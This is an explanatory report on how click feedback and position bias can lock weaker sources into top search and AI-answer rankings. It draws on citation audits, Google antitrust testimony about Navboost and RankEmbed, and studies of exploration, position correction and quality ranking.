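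*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found the opposite. Across 2.8 million results from 243 countries, AI Overviews linked significantly more to the top 1,000 sites. The studies may disagree partly because they measured popularity differently. The two that found less reliance on popular sites both used the public Tranco ranking, while Aral and colleagues used a list from the technology company Cisco. Aral and colleagues' queries also covered far more countries.

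AI systems vary widely in how concentrated their citations are. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the 25 most-cited sites received 31.6% of Perplexity's citations, 29.9% of ChatGPT's, 27.9% of Gemini's and 15.6% of Copilot's. However, ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated by the Gini coefficient, and Perplexity's were less concentrated than Gemini's. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the top 20 news outlets received 67.3% of news citations by OpenAI's models. These figures are hard to compare across audits because the queries, kinds of site and measures differ.

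*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared AI citations with traffic to news sites in 77 countries. The study measured concentration by summing the squares of the outlets' shares, which gives large outlets more weight. Depending on the AI system, citations were typically 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries, so the systems were not simply copying existing popularity. Carragher notes that some extra concentration may be unavoidable because AI answers cite few sources, and that only data over time could show whether traffic later follows the citations.

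### Why concentration does not prove lock-in

A few sources can dominate for reasons unrelated to past clicks, such as belonging to the search company or holding much of the relevant material. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, sent the same 500 questions to both companies' search engines. In Baidu's AI overviews for Chinese queries, one site received 27.1% of all source mentions, compared with 5.5% to 6.6% for the leading site in Google's. The most frequent sources on Baidu included its own encyclopedia, question-and-answer site and publishing platform. Baidu may favour its own services, or those services may hold much of the relevant Chinese material.

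The supply of pages matters too. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, searched for 1,901 news events in nine countries and calculated an "effective number" of outlets. A value of 100 means results for different events overlapped as much as if the engine had drawn them evenly from 100 outlets. For queries about all nine countries, Google's effective number was 124 when the researchers searched in English from the United States, but 76.5 when they searched in the local language from the country concerned. The events were the same, so the difference may partly reflect how many outlets cover them in each language, though Google might also rank differently by language or location.

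Other outlets have a large audience that search did not create. The BBC receives 40% of the British news traffic in the data that Carragher analysed, but it was a national broadcaster long before it had a website. People may seek it out by name or trust it more when they see it in search results. Its share of traffic alone therefore cannot show how much of its audience depends on its rank.

Lock-in can make traffic less concentrated. In the two-source example with a position ratio of 2, the top source gets 71% of the clicks if it is the better one, but only 62% if the worse one is locked in at the top. This is because the better source's quality adds to the advantage of the top position when it is ranked first, but partly offsets that advantage when it is ranked second.

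To find lock-in, researchers therefore need a measure of quality that does not depend on links or clicks. Grossman and colleagues came closest by using credibility ratings of news sites in their searches about American politicians. They found that 10.6% of the sources in Google's ordinary results came from sites with medium or low ratings. But they did not check whether more credible pages ranked below these sources, or whether past clicks had put the weaker sources ahead.

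## How large search engines use clicks, and what AI answers change

How a search engine uses clicks partly determines whether past clicks have put weaker sources ahead. Search companies normally keep this secret, but an antitrust case has made some of Google's methods public. In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search by signing exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its engine the default. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) set out the remedies and described the data that Google keeps about its users.

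### What Navboost stores and where it acts

Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, described the ranking process under oath in October 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), a query can match as many as ten million pages. Google retrieves tens of thousands from its index, scores them with many signals and keeps the best few hundred. Machine-learning models then adjust the scores. Google applies one of them, RankBrain, to only the top 20 or 30 pages, partly because it takes a lot of computing power.

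Navboost, which counts clicks on each page for each query, helps select the few hundred pages. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, called it "just a giant table". It dates from about 2005 and held 18 months of clicks until 2017, when Google cut this to 13 months.

A companion system, Glue, covers the other items on a results page, such as maps and images. Its data include the query, the user's location and device, the results shown, the user's clicks and time spent on the page. Google therefore has the raw data it would need to correct clicks for position.

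Navboost keeps separate data for different places and for phones and desktop computers. An internal newsletter from 2014 explained why with the query "Norton Pub". On phones, two of the three most-clicked results were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which was little use to people elsewhere. On desktop computers, people typing the same words wanted a publishing company. Keeping the data separate stops one group's clicks from deciding the order for another, but it also leaves fewer clicks in each group, so chance early clicks could matter more for rare queries.

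Google's click signal historically measured how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results, according to notes of a 2025 call with the engineer HJ Kim (a trial exhibit on the U.S. Department of Justice's website). Such a signal should reduce the advantage of a top result that people open and quickly leave, but it would reduce the advantage less for a frightening page about vaccines that keeps worried parents reading.

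Google also uses clicks to train ranking models. Nayak confirmed that RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed BERT learn partly from queries and clicks. RankEmbed represents queries and pages as points in a mathematical space and finds pages close to the query. A page can therefore benefit from clicks on similar pages, even if nobody has clicked it.

### How other signals limit the effect of clicks

Nayak testified that Navboost was "by no means the only factor" in selecting pages. Other signals measure how well a page's text matches the query, how other pages link to it and how close a business is to the user. Many pages have no recorded clicks, and these signals give new ones a way into the results that ranking by clicks alone would not. Navboost cannot raise the ranking of a page that Google has failed to retrieve.

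Google also checks its rankings by having about 16,000 raters around the world score search results. Nayak agreed that these scores are Google's main measure of quality. An engineer can test a new idea on perhaps 15,000 rated queries. Such tests should catch a change that generally promotes bad pages, but they can easily miss a single query whose top result has stayed there by accident.

According to the notes of the 2025 call with Nayak, another exhibit on the U.S. Department of Justice's website, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because people can easily manipulate them and they are a poor measure of users' experience. The notes also mention reports that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur" came from a Holocaust denier. Google changed its system so that reliable results appeared first, instead of waiting for users' clicks to correct the order.

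Other signals change the lock-in rule. The notes describe Google's top-level signals as combinations of the logarithms of raw signals, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the raw numbers. Suppose an engine multiplies each source's recent clicks by a score for everything else. In the two-source example with a position ratio of 2, the worse source gets 40 clicks per hundred users from first place, and the better one gets 25 from second. The worse source stays on top unless the better one's other score is more than 1.6 times as high (40 ÷ 25). If the engine used the square root of clicks, which halves their weight in the sum of logarithms, a score about 1.26 times as high would be enough.

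Google keeps its ranking weights secret, and its signals other than clicks may not favour the better source. Kim described Google's page-quality score, which uses PageRank as an input, as largely static and tied to the site more than to the query. A well-known site may therefore have an advantage on a query before anyone has clicked its page, and keep it even if the page is poor.

The court record establishes that clicks affect Google's rankings and that Google's engineers knew about position bias, but not that any particular source keeps a high rank because that rank attracts clicks. According to notes of the Nayak call, an engineer corrected an early click signal for position, but the notes do not show whether Navboost includes such a correction.

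### What more clicks are worth

Search companies have good reasons to learn from clicks despite the bias. A human rater has to guess what a user meant by a query, whereas the user knows. Nayak accepted the example of a person searching for instructions on hanging a 500-pound picture who had already hung one. That person would judge the results differently from a rater who had never done it.

Clicks are most useful for rare queries, which together make up a large share of searches. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that 13 months of Google's user data equaled more than 17 years of Bing's, which means Google collects about 16 times as much in the same period.

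Suppose Google receives a rare query 160 times and Bing receives it ten times. When two pages are equally prominent, users click one 45% of the time and the other 30% of the time. If each engine ordered the pages by clicks after these searches, Bing would have about a one in four chance of putting the worse page first, and Google about a one in 400 chance.

But more clicks reduce only the random error, not the bias from position. If the worse page is always on top, where users are twice as likely to look, it gets more clicks on average than the better one. Without a correction for position, an engine with 160 searches would then be more likely to choose the worse page than one with ten.

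Estimates of the overall benefit to a large engine are modest. The court discussed an economics study led by Hunt Allcott, which estimated what would happen if Bing had Google's data on rare queries. Bing's click-through rate on desktop computers would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, and its market share would change by about one percentage point. The market-share estimate was more speculative because it also depended on how readily users would switch engines.

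Extra data might help more for smaller engines and for searches on phones. Bing handled 1.3% of mobile queries, compared with Google's 94.9%, so it had much less mobile data to learn from. A witness from the search engine DuckDuckGo testified that Google's data could speed up its progress by years, especially on rare queries, although DuckDuckGo would benefit from a ruling that gave it the data. The court found that the point at which extra data stop helping much was far from established.

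Better language models can replace some of the clicks. Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ranking models and got better results. Nayak testified in 2023 that RankEmbed BERT had particularly helped with rare queries, but according to the notes of the 2025 call, RankEmbed can perform poorly on them. The two statements may refer to different versions. In 2025 the court accepted that language models had reduced the need for user data, but saw no evidence that they had replaced that data.

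### Duties to share click data

The court ordered Google to share some of its data because it considered Google's larger click record partly a result of the illegal contracts. Google must give qualified competitors the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed at least twice, up to a limit the court would set later. It does not have to hand over the models themselves or its ranking signals. The judgment lasts six years. A later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, dealt with disputes over the wording of the final judgment.

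Google objected that rivals would copy its innovations instead of developing their own. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, argued that the court had cut back the original proposals so much that the data sharing might achieve little.

Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google argues that it competed on the merits, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the court overturns the monopoly finding, Google's duty to share data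 in the United States will lose its legal basis.

Separately from that case, Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest search companies to share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with rival engines on fair terms, after anonymizing personal data. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must comply. Google has to begin sharing by January 2027, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026).

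The European order provides for much more frequent sharing than the American one. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that rivals get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. The records include the user's region, and both search engines and AI chatbots can qualify for access.

Google had tried to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the European data. That would probably have removed many of the rare queries rivals most need help with. But an unusual query can reveal who typed it, and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told AP that the order would expose Europeans' private searches without adequate anonymisation.

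Sharing data could weaken Google's advantage over its rivals without weakening the advantage of the sources that Google already ranks highly. Google's expert witness James Allan testified that a competitor could train a language model on the data to mimic Google's ranking. The court considered this concern overstated because the data alone would not reproduce Google's technology. But to the extent that a rival succeeded, it would also copy Google's mistakes.

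In the vaccine example, a rival that ranked the two sources by their clicks on Google, 240 for the parenting site and 180 for the health agency, would also put the parenting site first. It could avoid this by using the data on rankings and views to correct for position. If Google had always shown the sources in the same order, the rival would also need other evidence, such as clicks from its own users who saw the reverse order.

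### Fewer clicks on the listed sources

Google's AI Overviews give many users an answer before they reach the list of sources. In *Google users are less likely to click on links…* (2025), Pew Research Center analyzed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

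The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them more often for long queries and questions, and some of these have short answers that people could have read in the results without clicking. A cleaner test would show or hide the summary at random for the same queries.

If summaries reduced clicks on every listed source by the same proportion, the position ratio would not change. A worse source could stay on top under the same conditions, but the ranking would adjust more slowly. In the earlier example where 90% of users examined second place, the better source needed about 2,000 users to overcome a lead of 100 clicks. If clicks fell from 15% to 8% of visits, as in Pew's comparison, the better source would need about 3,750 users.

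The fall may be uneven, though. People who still click after reading a summary may want more detail and look further down the list, which would reduce the top result's advantage. But a long summary pushes the list down the screen, so fewer people may scroll past the first source. A missing click also becomes harder to interpret, because the user may have been satisfied with the summary or may have given up.

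### How past clicks can reach an AI answer

An AI answer can depend on past clicks even if its readers don't click anything. According to the notes of the Nayak call, Google's FastSearch product demonstrates the quality of RankEmbed, and the Gemini chatbot can use FastSearch to find material for its answers. Since RankEmbed learns partly from clicks, position bias in those clicks could affect which sources reach the chatbot. This is an inference, and RankEmbed is also trained on human raters' scores, which may offset some of the bias.

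The use of clicks in the language models themselves is less clear. Google does not use query and click data in the first stage of training its Gemini models. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google considered doing so but decided the benefits did not justify it. Google does use "Search data" to train a model that helps write AI Overviews, but the court heard no explanation of what these data were, how much Google used or how much they mattered.

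The court therefore excluded the training data for generative AI models from the sharing order. It found no evidence that Google's larger click record made its AI answers better than its competitors', and noted that Gemini had no distinct advantage in factual accuracy. This finding is about competition between AI products, so it does not show whether past clicks influence which sources an AI answer cites.

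AI answers may also change how much an early lead helps a source. The most-cited sources can reach many readers through the summary without gaining many clicks. If the engine updates its rankings only from clicks, this extra exposure does little to keep those sources on top. If it learned from how people responded to the summaries, for example by rewarding sources cited in summaries that ended the search, a new self-reinforcing loop could form. Users would be judging the summary as a whole, so it would be hard to tell which source deserved the credit.

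### When an assistant chooses the source

An assistant that searches for a user could weaken position bias by reading every result it receives. In *CITECHOICE*, reordering the results affected AI agents' citations much less than the raw data suggested. Citations may therefore follow search rank largely because higher-ranked documents are more useful to the assistant.

Rank can still decide which documents the assistant reads. Suppose an assistant reads the first five results carefully and ignores the rest. A source in fifth place then has as good a chance of being cited as an equally useful source in first place, but a source in sixth place has none. If the engine also treated citations as evidence of quality, only the first five sources would keep collecting that evidence. With human readers, a much better source lower down can sometimes overcome the position ratio. With a strict cut-off,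 even a far better source in sixth place could rise only through other signals or a change in the order.

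## Tests of ways to weaken the feedback

An engine can change the order for some users to find out whether a lower source is better. In the two-source example with a position ratio of 2, suppose the worse source is on top but the engine swaps the two for a random 10% of users. If the engine still ranks by total clicks, the worse source stays ahead, with 38 clicks per hundred users compared with 27.5 for the better source. The better source would overtake it only if the engine swapped them for more than a third of users.

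The swaps help much more if the engine compares the two sources' click rates in the same position. After 2,000 users, the worse source has about 720 clicks from 1,800 showings in first place (40%), and the better one has about 100 from 200 (50%). The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 3 to 17 percentage points, so the engine can identify the better source with fair confidence. If the better source had been on top from the start, users would have lost only half a relevant result per hundred searches because of the same swaps.

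### Random promotion of unknown pages

Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, proposed a small amount of randomness to help good new pages that nobody has found yet. Their engine builds each list of results in three steps:

1. It takes the matching pages that no user has visited, as far as it can tell, and shuffles them.
2. It sorts the other matching pages by popularity.
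3. It fills each place in turn, taking the next page from the shuffled group with a probability of 10% and the next popular page otherwise. It can also reserve first place for the most popular page.

When first place is reserved for the top-ranked page, a list of ten results contains 0.9 unvisited pages on average, and about 39% of lists contain none. Pandey and colleagues expected most users not to notice.

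They tested this method only in simulation, using a version of Cho and Roy's model. In that model, a good page eventually overtakes a worse one, and promotion makes this happen sooner. In a typical community of 10,000 pages with 1,000 visits a day, most of the best pages were almost unknown for most of their lifetimes under a strict popularity ranking. With 20% randomness, nearly everyone knew of them for most of that time.

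Pandey and colleagues measured the average quality of the pages that users visited over a long period, which reflects both the benefits and the drawbacks of random promotion. Promotion improved this average substantially in most kinds of community, and 10% randomness brought most of the benefit. The paper plots these gains but gives no overall percentage. When the average page got 1,000 visits a day, promotion was unnecessary because users found the good pages anyway.

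Promoting only unvisited pages worked better than promoting pages at random. It reduces the delay that newcomers face, but it would not undo lock-in between two established sources. In the vaccine example, the health agency already has clicks, so it would not qualify for promotion.

Pandey and colleagues also ran a live test on a website of jokes and quotations. Over 45 days, 962 volunteers rated items as funny, neutral or not funny. One group saw a list ranked by funny votes, and a second group saw the same kind of list with all unviewed items inserted in random order from 21st place down. The site always offered 1,000 items and replaced each one after at most 30 days. In the last 15 days, the share of funny votes was about 60% higher in the second group.

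This is a large gain for a change that left the first 20 places alone. Visits to items on the site fell with rank to the power 3/2, a pattern that sends about 15% of visits to items below 20th place. That was apparently enough to find better jokes. However, the comparison list put new items at an unusual disadvantage, because the site broke ties in favour of older items and so started new ones at the very bottom. Each version also ran only once, so chance early votes may account for some of the difference. The test supports giving unknown items a chance, but it did not try placing them at random near the top, where doing so would harm users more.

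Spammers can also exploit random promotion. If 100 genuine new pages are competing for promotion and a spammer adds 900, nine in ten promoted places go to spam. A page stops qualifying after its first recorded visit, but the spammer can easily replace it. The simulations don't model this abuse, because every new page has the same quality as the page it replaces. They do show a milder form of crowding. Promotion helped less when pages had short lives, because more new pages then competed for the promoted places. A search engine could screen out spam first or limit the number of promoted pages per site, but screening by links or past clicks would exclude the new pages that promotion is meant to help.

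### What exploration costs on large services

Several recommendation services have measured the downside of exploration with real users. *Online Matching* (2023) describes an experiment with tens of millions of newly uploaded videos. The engineers split the users into two groups and gave each group a different tenth of the new videos to draw on. If both groups had drawn on the same videos, a video that one group discovered would have become available to the other, and the experiment would not have measured the benefit of exploration. Exploration increased the number of videos that reached an audience, and total user engagement fell by only 0.05%.

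The benefits of exploration may take longer to appear than its drawbacks. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports on three months of tests at a short-video platform with billions of users. Exploration gave new and rarely seen videos more exposure, which changed what the platform could recommend and later improved users' experience. A short test that measured only engagement would miss much of that gain.

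Exploration can also help the people who see the unfamiliar items. *PIE* (2023) tested recommendations outside users' known interests and counted strong connections between users and creators. These connections rose by 0.55% even when the system did not learn from users' responses, and by 3.5% when it did. Learning from the responses made no detectable difference to users who saw no exploratory items.

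These results come from feeds, where people can skip a bad video in seconds. Someone with a medical question may act on a bad page, and engagement figures would not show the harm. Exploration also hurts users more near the top of a list when they want one right answer, as the swaps in Google's email and file search showed. Keeping the usual first result in place, as Pandey and colleagues suggest, avoids the most harmful experiments. But the engine then can't test other sources in first place, where lock-in affects the most users.

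### Correcting for position before ranking

An engine can instead leave the order alone and change what it learns from clicks. At Zalando, Dzhoha and colleagues added position as an input to the model that ranks products, so that during training it could attribute some clicks to a product's place on the page. When the model ranked products for customers, it assigned them all the same position. The team chose this method over inverse propensity weighting because the weights are hard to estimate accurately and make the results more variable.

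They trained the model on 250 million shopping sessions and tested it on sessions from the following day. The table compares five rankings with Zalando's existing one. Popularity here is the average number of recent interactions with the six highest-ranked products.

| Ranking | Popularity of the top six | Relevance score | Share of relevant products in the top six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild correction | −4.3% | +0.2% | −0.2% |
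| Stronger correction | −8.7% | −1.4% | −1.0% |
| Strongest correction | −14.7% | −2.7% | −1.6% |
| Most popular first | +129.1% | −14.8% | −28.9% |
| Random order | −48.2% | −27.1% | −49.5% |

A random order spreads attention most evenly but is useless to customers, so spreading attention more evenly is not enough. The stronger corrections may have treated some clicks that products had earned as effects of position. But the test also favours the old ranking, because the last column counts products that customers chose from the old order, which gave some products better places than others. The relevance score corrects for this only to the extent that the engineers estimated the position bias accurately.

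Dzhoha and colleagues then tested the mild correction on live traffic for several weeks. It had no statistically significant effect on customer engagement or financial results. The popularity of the top six products fell by 5.7%. Counting from the most popular, the number of products that made up 10% of all interactions rose by 3.1%, while the number that made up 90% rose by only 0.5%.

The correction therefore moved a little attention away from the most popular products without detectable harm. The test is weaker evidence about lock-in. If good products had been stuck below worse ones, customers should have benefited when those products moved up, but the test found no such benefit. This could be because position bias had done little damage to Zalando's ranking, because the correction removed only part of the bias, or because a few weeks was too short for the feedback to change much.

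For lock-in, underestimating position bias is a more lasting error than overestimating it. If engineers underestimate it, the order may never change, so nothing draws their attention to the mistake. If they overestimate it in a ranking by corrected clicks, two similar sources keep swapping places, because whichever is lower gains faster. Users sometimes see the worse source first, but every swap gives the engineers new data to improve their estimate.

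In *InfoRank*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to correct position bias and popularity bias together. Their model estimates how likely a user is to see an item and how relevant it is to them. Training penalises any connection between the two estimates that known features of the user and item do not explain. The chance of seeing an item can vary with the user and the product, because people shopping for something expensive may look further down the list. The method ranked items more accurately than existing methods on three datasets. These recorded clicks cannot show whether the feedback weakens, because they came from people who saw an older ranking.

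### Ranking by what people do after they click

In the randomly ordered Expedia lists, position affected which hotels people clicked but not whether they then booked. An engine could therefore rank items by their success per click, such as the share of listeners who download a song after playing it. This method, known as quality ranking in research on cultural markets, would avoid much of the position bias without requiring an estimate of where people look.

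In *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Van Hentenryck and colleagues simulated ranking songs by quality, using a model of how Music Lab participants had behaved. They invented the 50 songs and their qualities. Simulated listeners were more likely to play a song if it was high on the list or had many downloads, and the top place was four times as visible as the bottom one. The researchers ran each ranking 400 times, with 20,000 plays per run.

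When the list ranked songs by downloads, the results varied greatly from run to run. When it ranked them by quality, the best song got the most downloads every time, and its total hardly varied. This was still true when the best songs were the least appealing before people played them.

Quality ranking works because it gives the advantage of first place to the better song. In the model, a song's chance of being the next download is proportional to the product of its place's visibility, its current appeal (which grows with its downloads) and its quality. Suppose two songs have equal appeal and qualities of 0.4 and 0.5, and first place is twice as visible as second. If the worse song is on top, its chance relative to the better song's is 0.8 to 0.5, so it gains downloads faster. If the better song is on top, the ratio is 1.0 to 0.4 in its favour.

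The drawback is that in this model the best song eventually takes the whole market. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* proposes limiting this by showing customers a weaker signal of popularity, such as the square root of past purchases. By the paper's equations, the better of the two songs would then settle at about 86% of purchases, but if the shop kept the worse song on top, that song would settle at about 72%. The paper supports this proposal with proofs and simulations, not a test on real customers.

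Van Hentenryck and colleagues took each song's quality as given. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets*, simulated a shop that had to estimate it, starting with ten independent trials of each song and updating the estimates as people played and downloaded songs. The shop chose the order that would produce the most downloads from the next listener, rather than ranking by quality alone. The results were almost perfectly predictable when appeal and quality were unrelated. When the best songs were the least appealing, the results were less predictable and the best song did not reliably get the most downloads, although good songs still did better than when songs were ranked by downloads.

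Ranking songs to maximise immediate downloads can place a good song with a dull title too low for people to discover it. Van Hentenryck and colleagues give an example with three products and two customers. Maximising the chance of a sale to each customer in turn yields 0.946 expected purchases in total, while ranking by quality yields 0.975. Ranking by quality makes a sale to the first customer slightly less likely, but an early sale of the best product makes later sales more likely.

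### Quality ranking with real participants

In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2017), Abeliuk and colleagues tested quality ranking on people. They recruited 1,621 participants through Google advertisements. Each participant chose one of ten science stories to read and could then recommend it. The researchers split the participants into 16 parallel worlds of about 100 people each, with four worlds for each of the arrangements below. They measured a story's quality as the number of recommendations divided by the number of people who opened it. Where popularity was visible, the length of a bar showed each story's recommendations relative to those of the most recommended story.

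| Order of the stories | Popularity visible? | Leading story's share of recommendations | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By recommendations | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By estimated quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By estimated quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When the list ranked stories by recommendations, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and two of the winners were of relatively low quality. When the list ranked stories by quality but still showed their popularity, only two stories won, and they were about equally good. Results also differed significantly less between worlds, but recommendations were still much more concentrated than when the stories appeared in random order.

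The design made quality ranking look more predictable than it would be on a real site. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated quality from all 16 worlds together, so every world with quality ranking had the same order at any given moment. That alone would have made the results of those worlds more alike. As the researchers acknowledge, a real site has only one history from which to estimate quality. The statistical test also compared six pairs of worlds for each arrangement, but the pairs were not independent because they came from only four worlds.

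With less data, quality ranking can create a new kind of lock-in. Suppose that 45% of readers would recommend one story and 35% would recommend another. After ten people have read each, there is about a one in four chance that the worse story has more recommendations. If the site then ranks the better story low, few people will read it and correct the estimate, so quality ranking still needs some exploration. In one of the worlds with quality ranking, an early leader similarly attracted many clicks and kept first place for the first quarter of the experiment.

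A high success rate is no guarantee of accuracy either, since parents who open a frightening page about vaccines may also share it.

### Allowing for the number of sources on each side

None of these methods is designed to remove the few-get-richer effect, which can persist even when an engine corrects for position. Germano and colleagues propose that engines track how many sources each side has and use clicks in a way that does not depend on that number. They do not give a formula or test the idea, even in simulation.

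One simple version would multiply each source's clicks by the number of sources on its side. In the earlier example of three pages warning about vaccines and 17 reassuring ones, this would give every page a score of about 40 from the users who prefer its side, so neither side would start with an advantage. The adjusted score would have to replace the raw count at every update, because otherwise the pages on the smaller side would keep rising in the ranking.

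This version would be easy to manipulate. If someone added 17 reassuring pages that nobody read, the multiplier for that side would double, and so would the score of every page on it that people did read. The engine would also have to decide which pages are on the same side, which is harder for news articles than for pictures of cats and dogs. Finally, the adjustment would remove a benefit of the few-get-richer effect, which helps people find relevant sources when only a few exist.

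Germano and colleagues also warn that exploration could backfire. Engines sometimes insert items from a minority class to learn more about them, but the people who want that class then spread their clicks over more items. Each item may fall in the ranking as a result, and the class as a whole could get fewer clicks than before, as the dissenting sites do in Germano and Sobbrio's example.

The warning applies when the engine adds items and then ranks them by clicks. It applies less to random promotion, which ranks unknown pages high regardless of their clicks, at least until someone visits them. The evidence from the picture experiment is also mixed, because eight dog pictures drew slightly more clicks than three. An engine designed to learn about individual sources could avoid the problem by reserving a fixed share of places for exploration, so that the number of clicks it learns from does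 not depend on how well the minority class already ranks.
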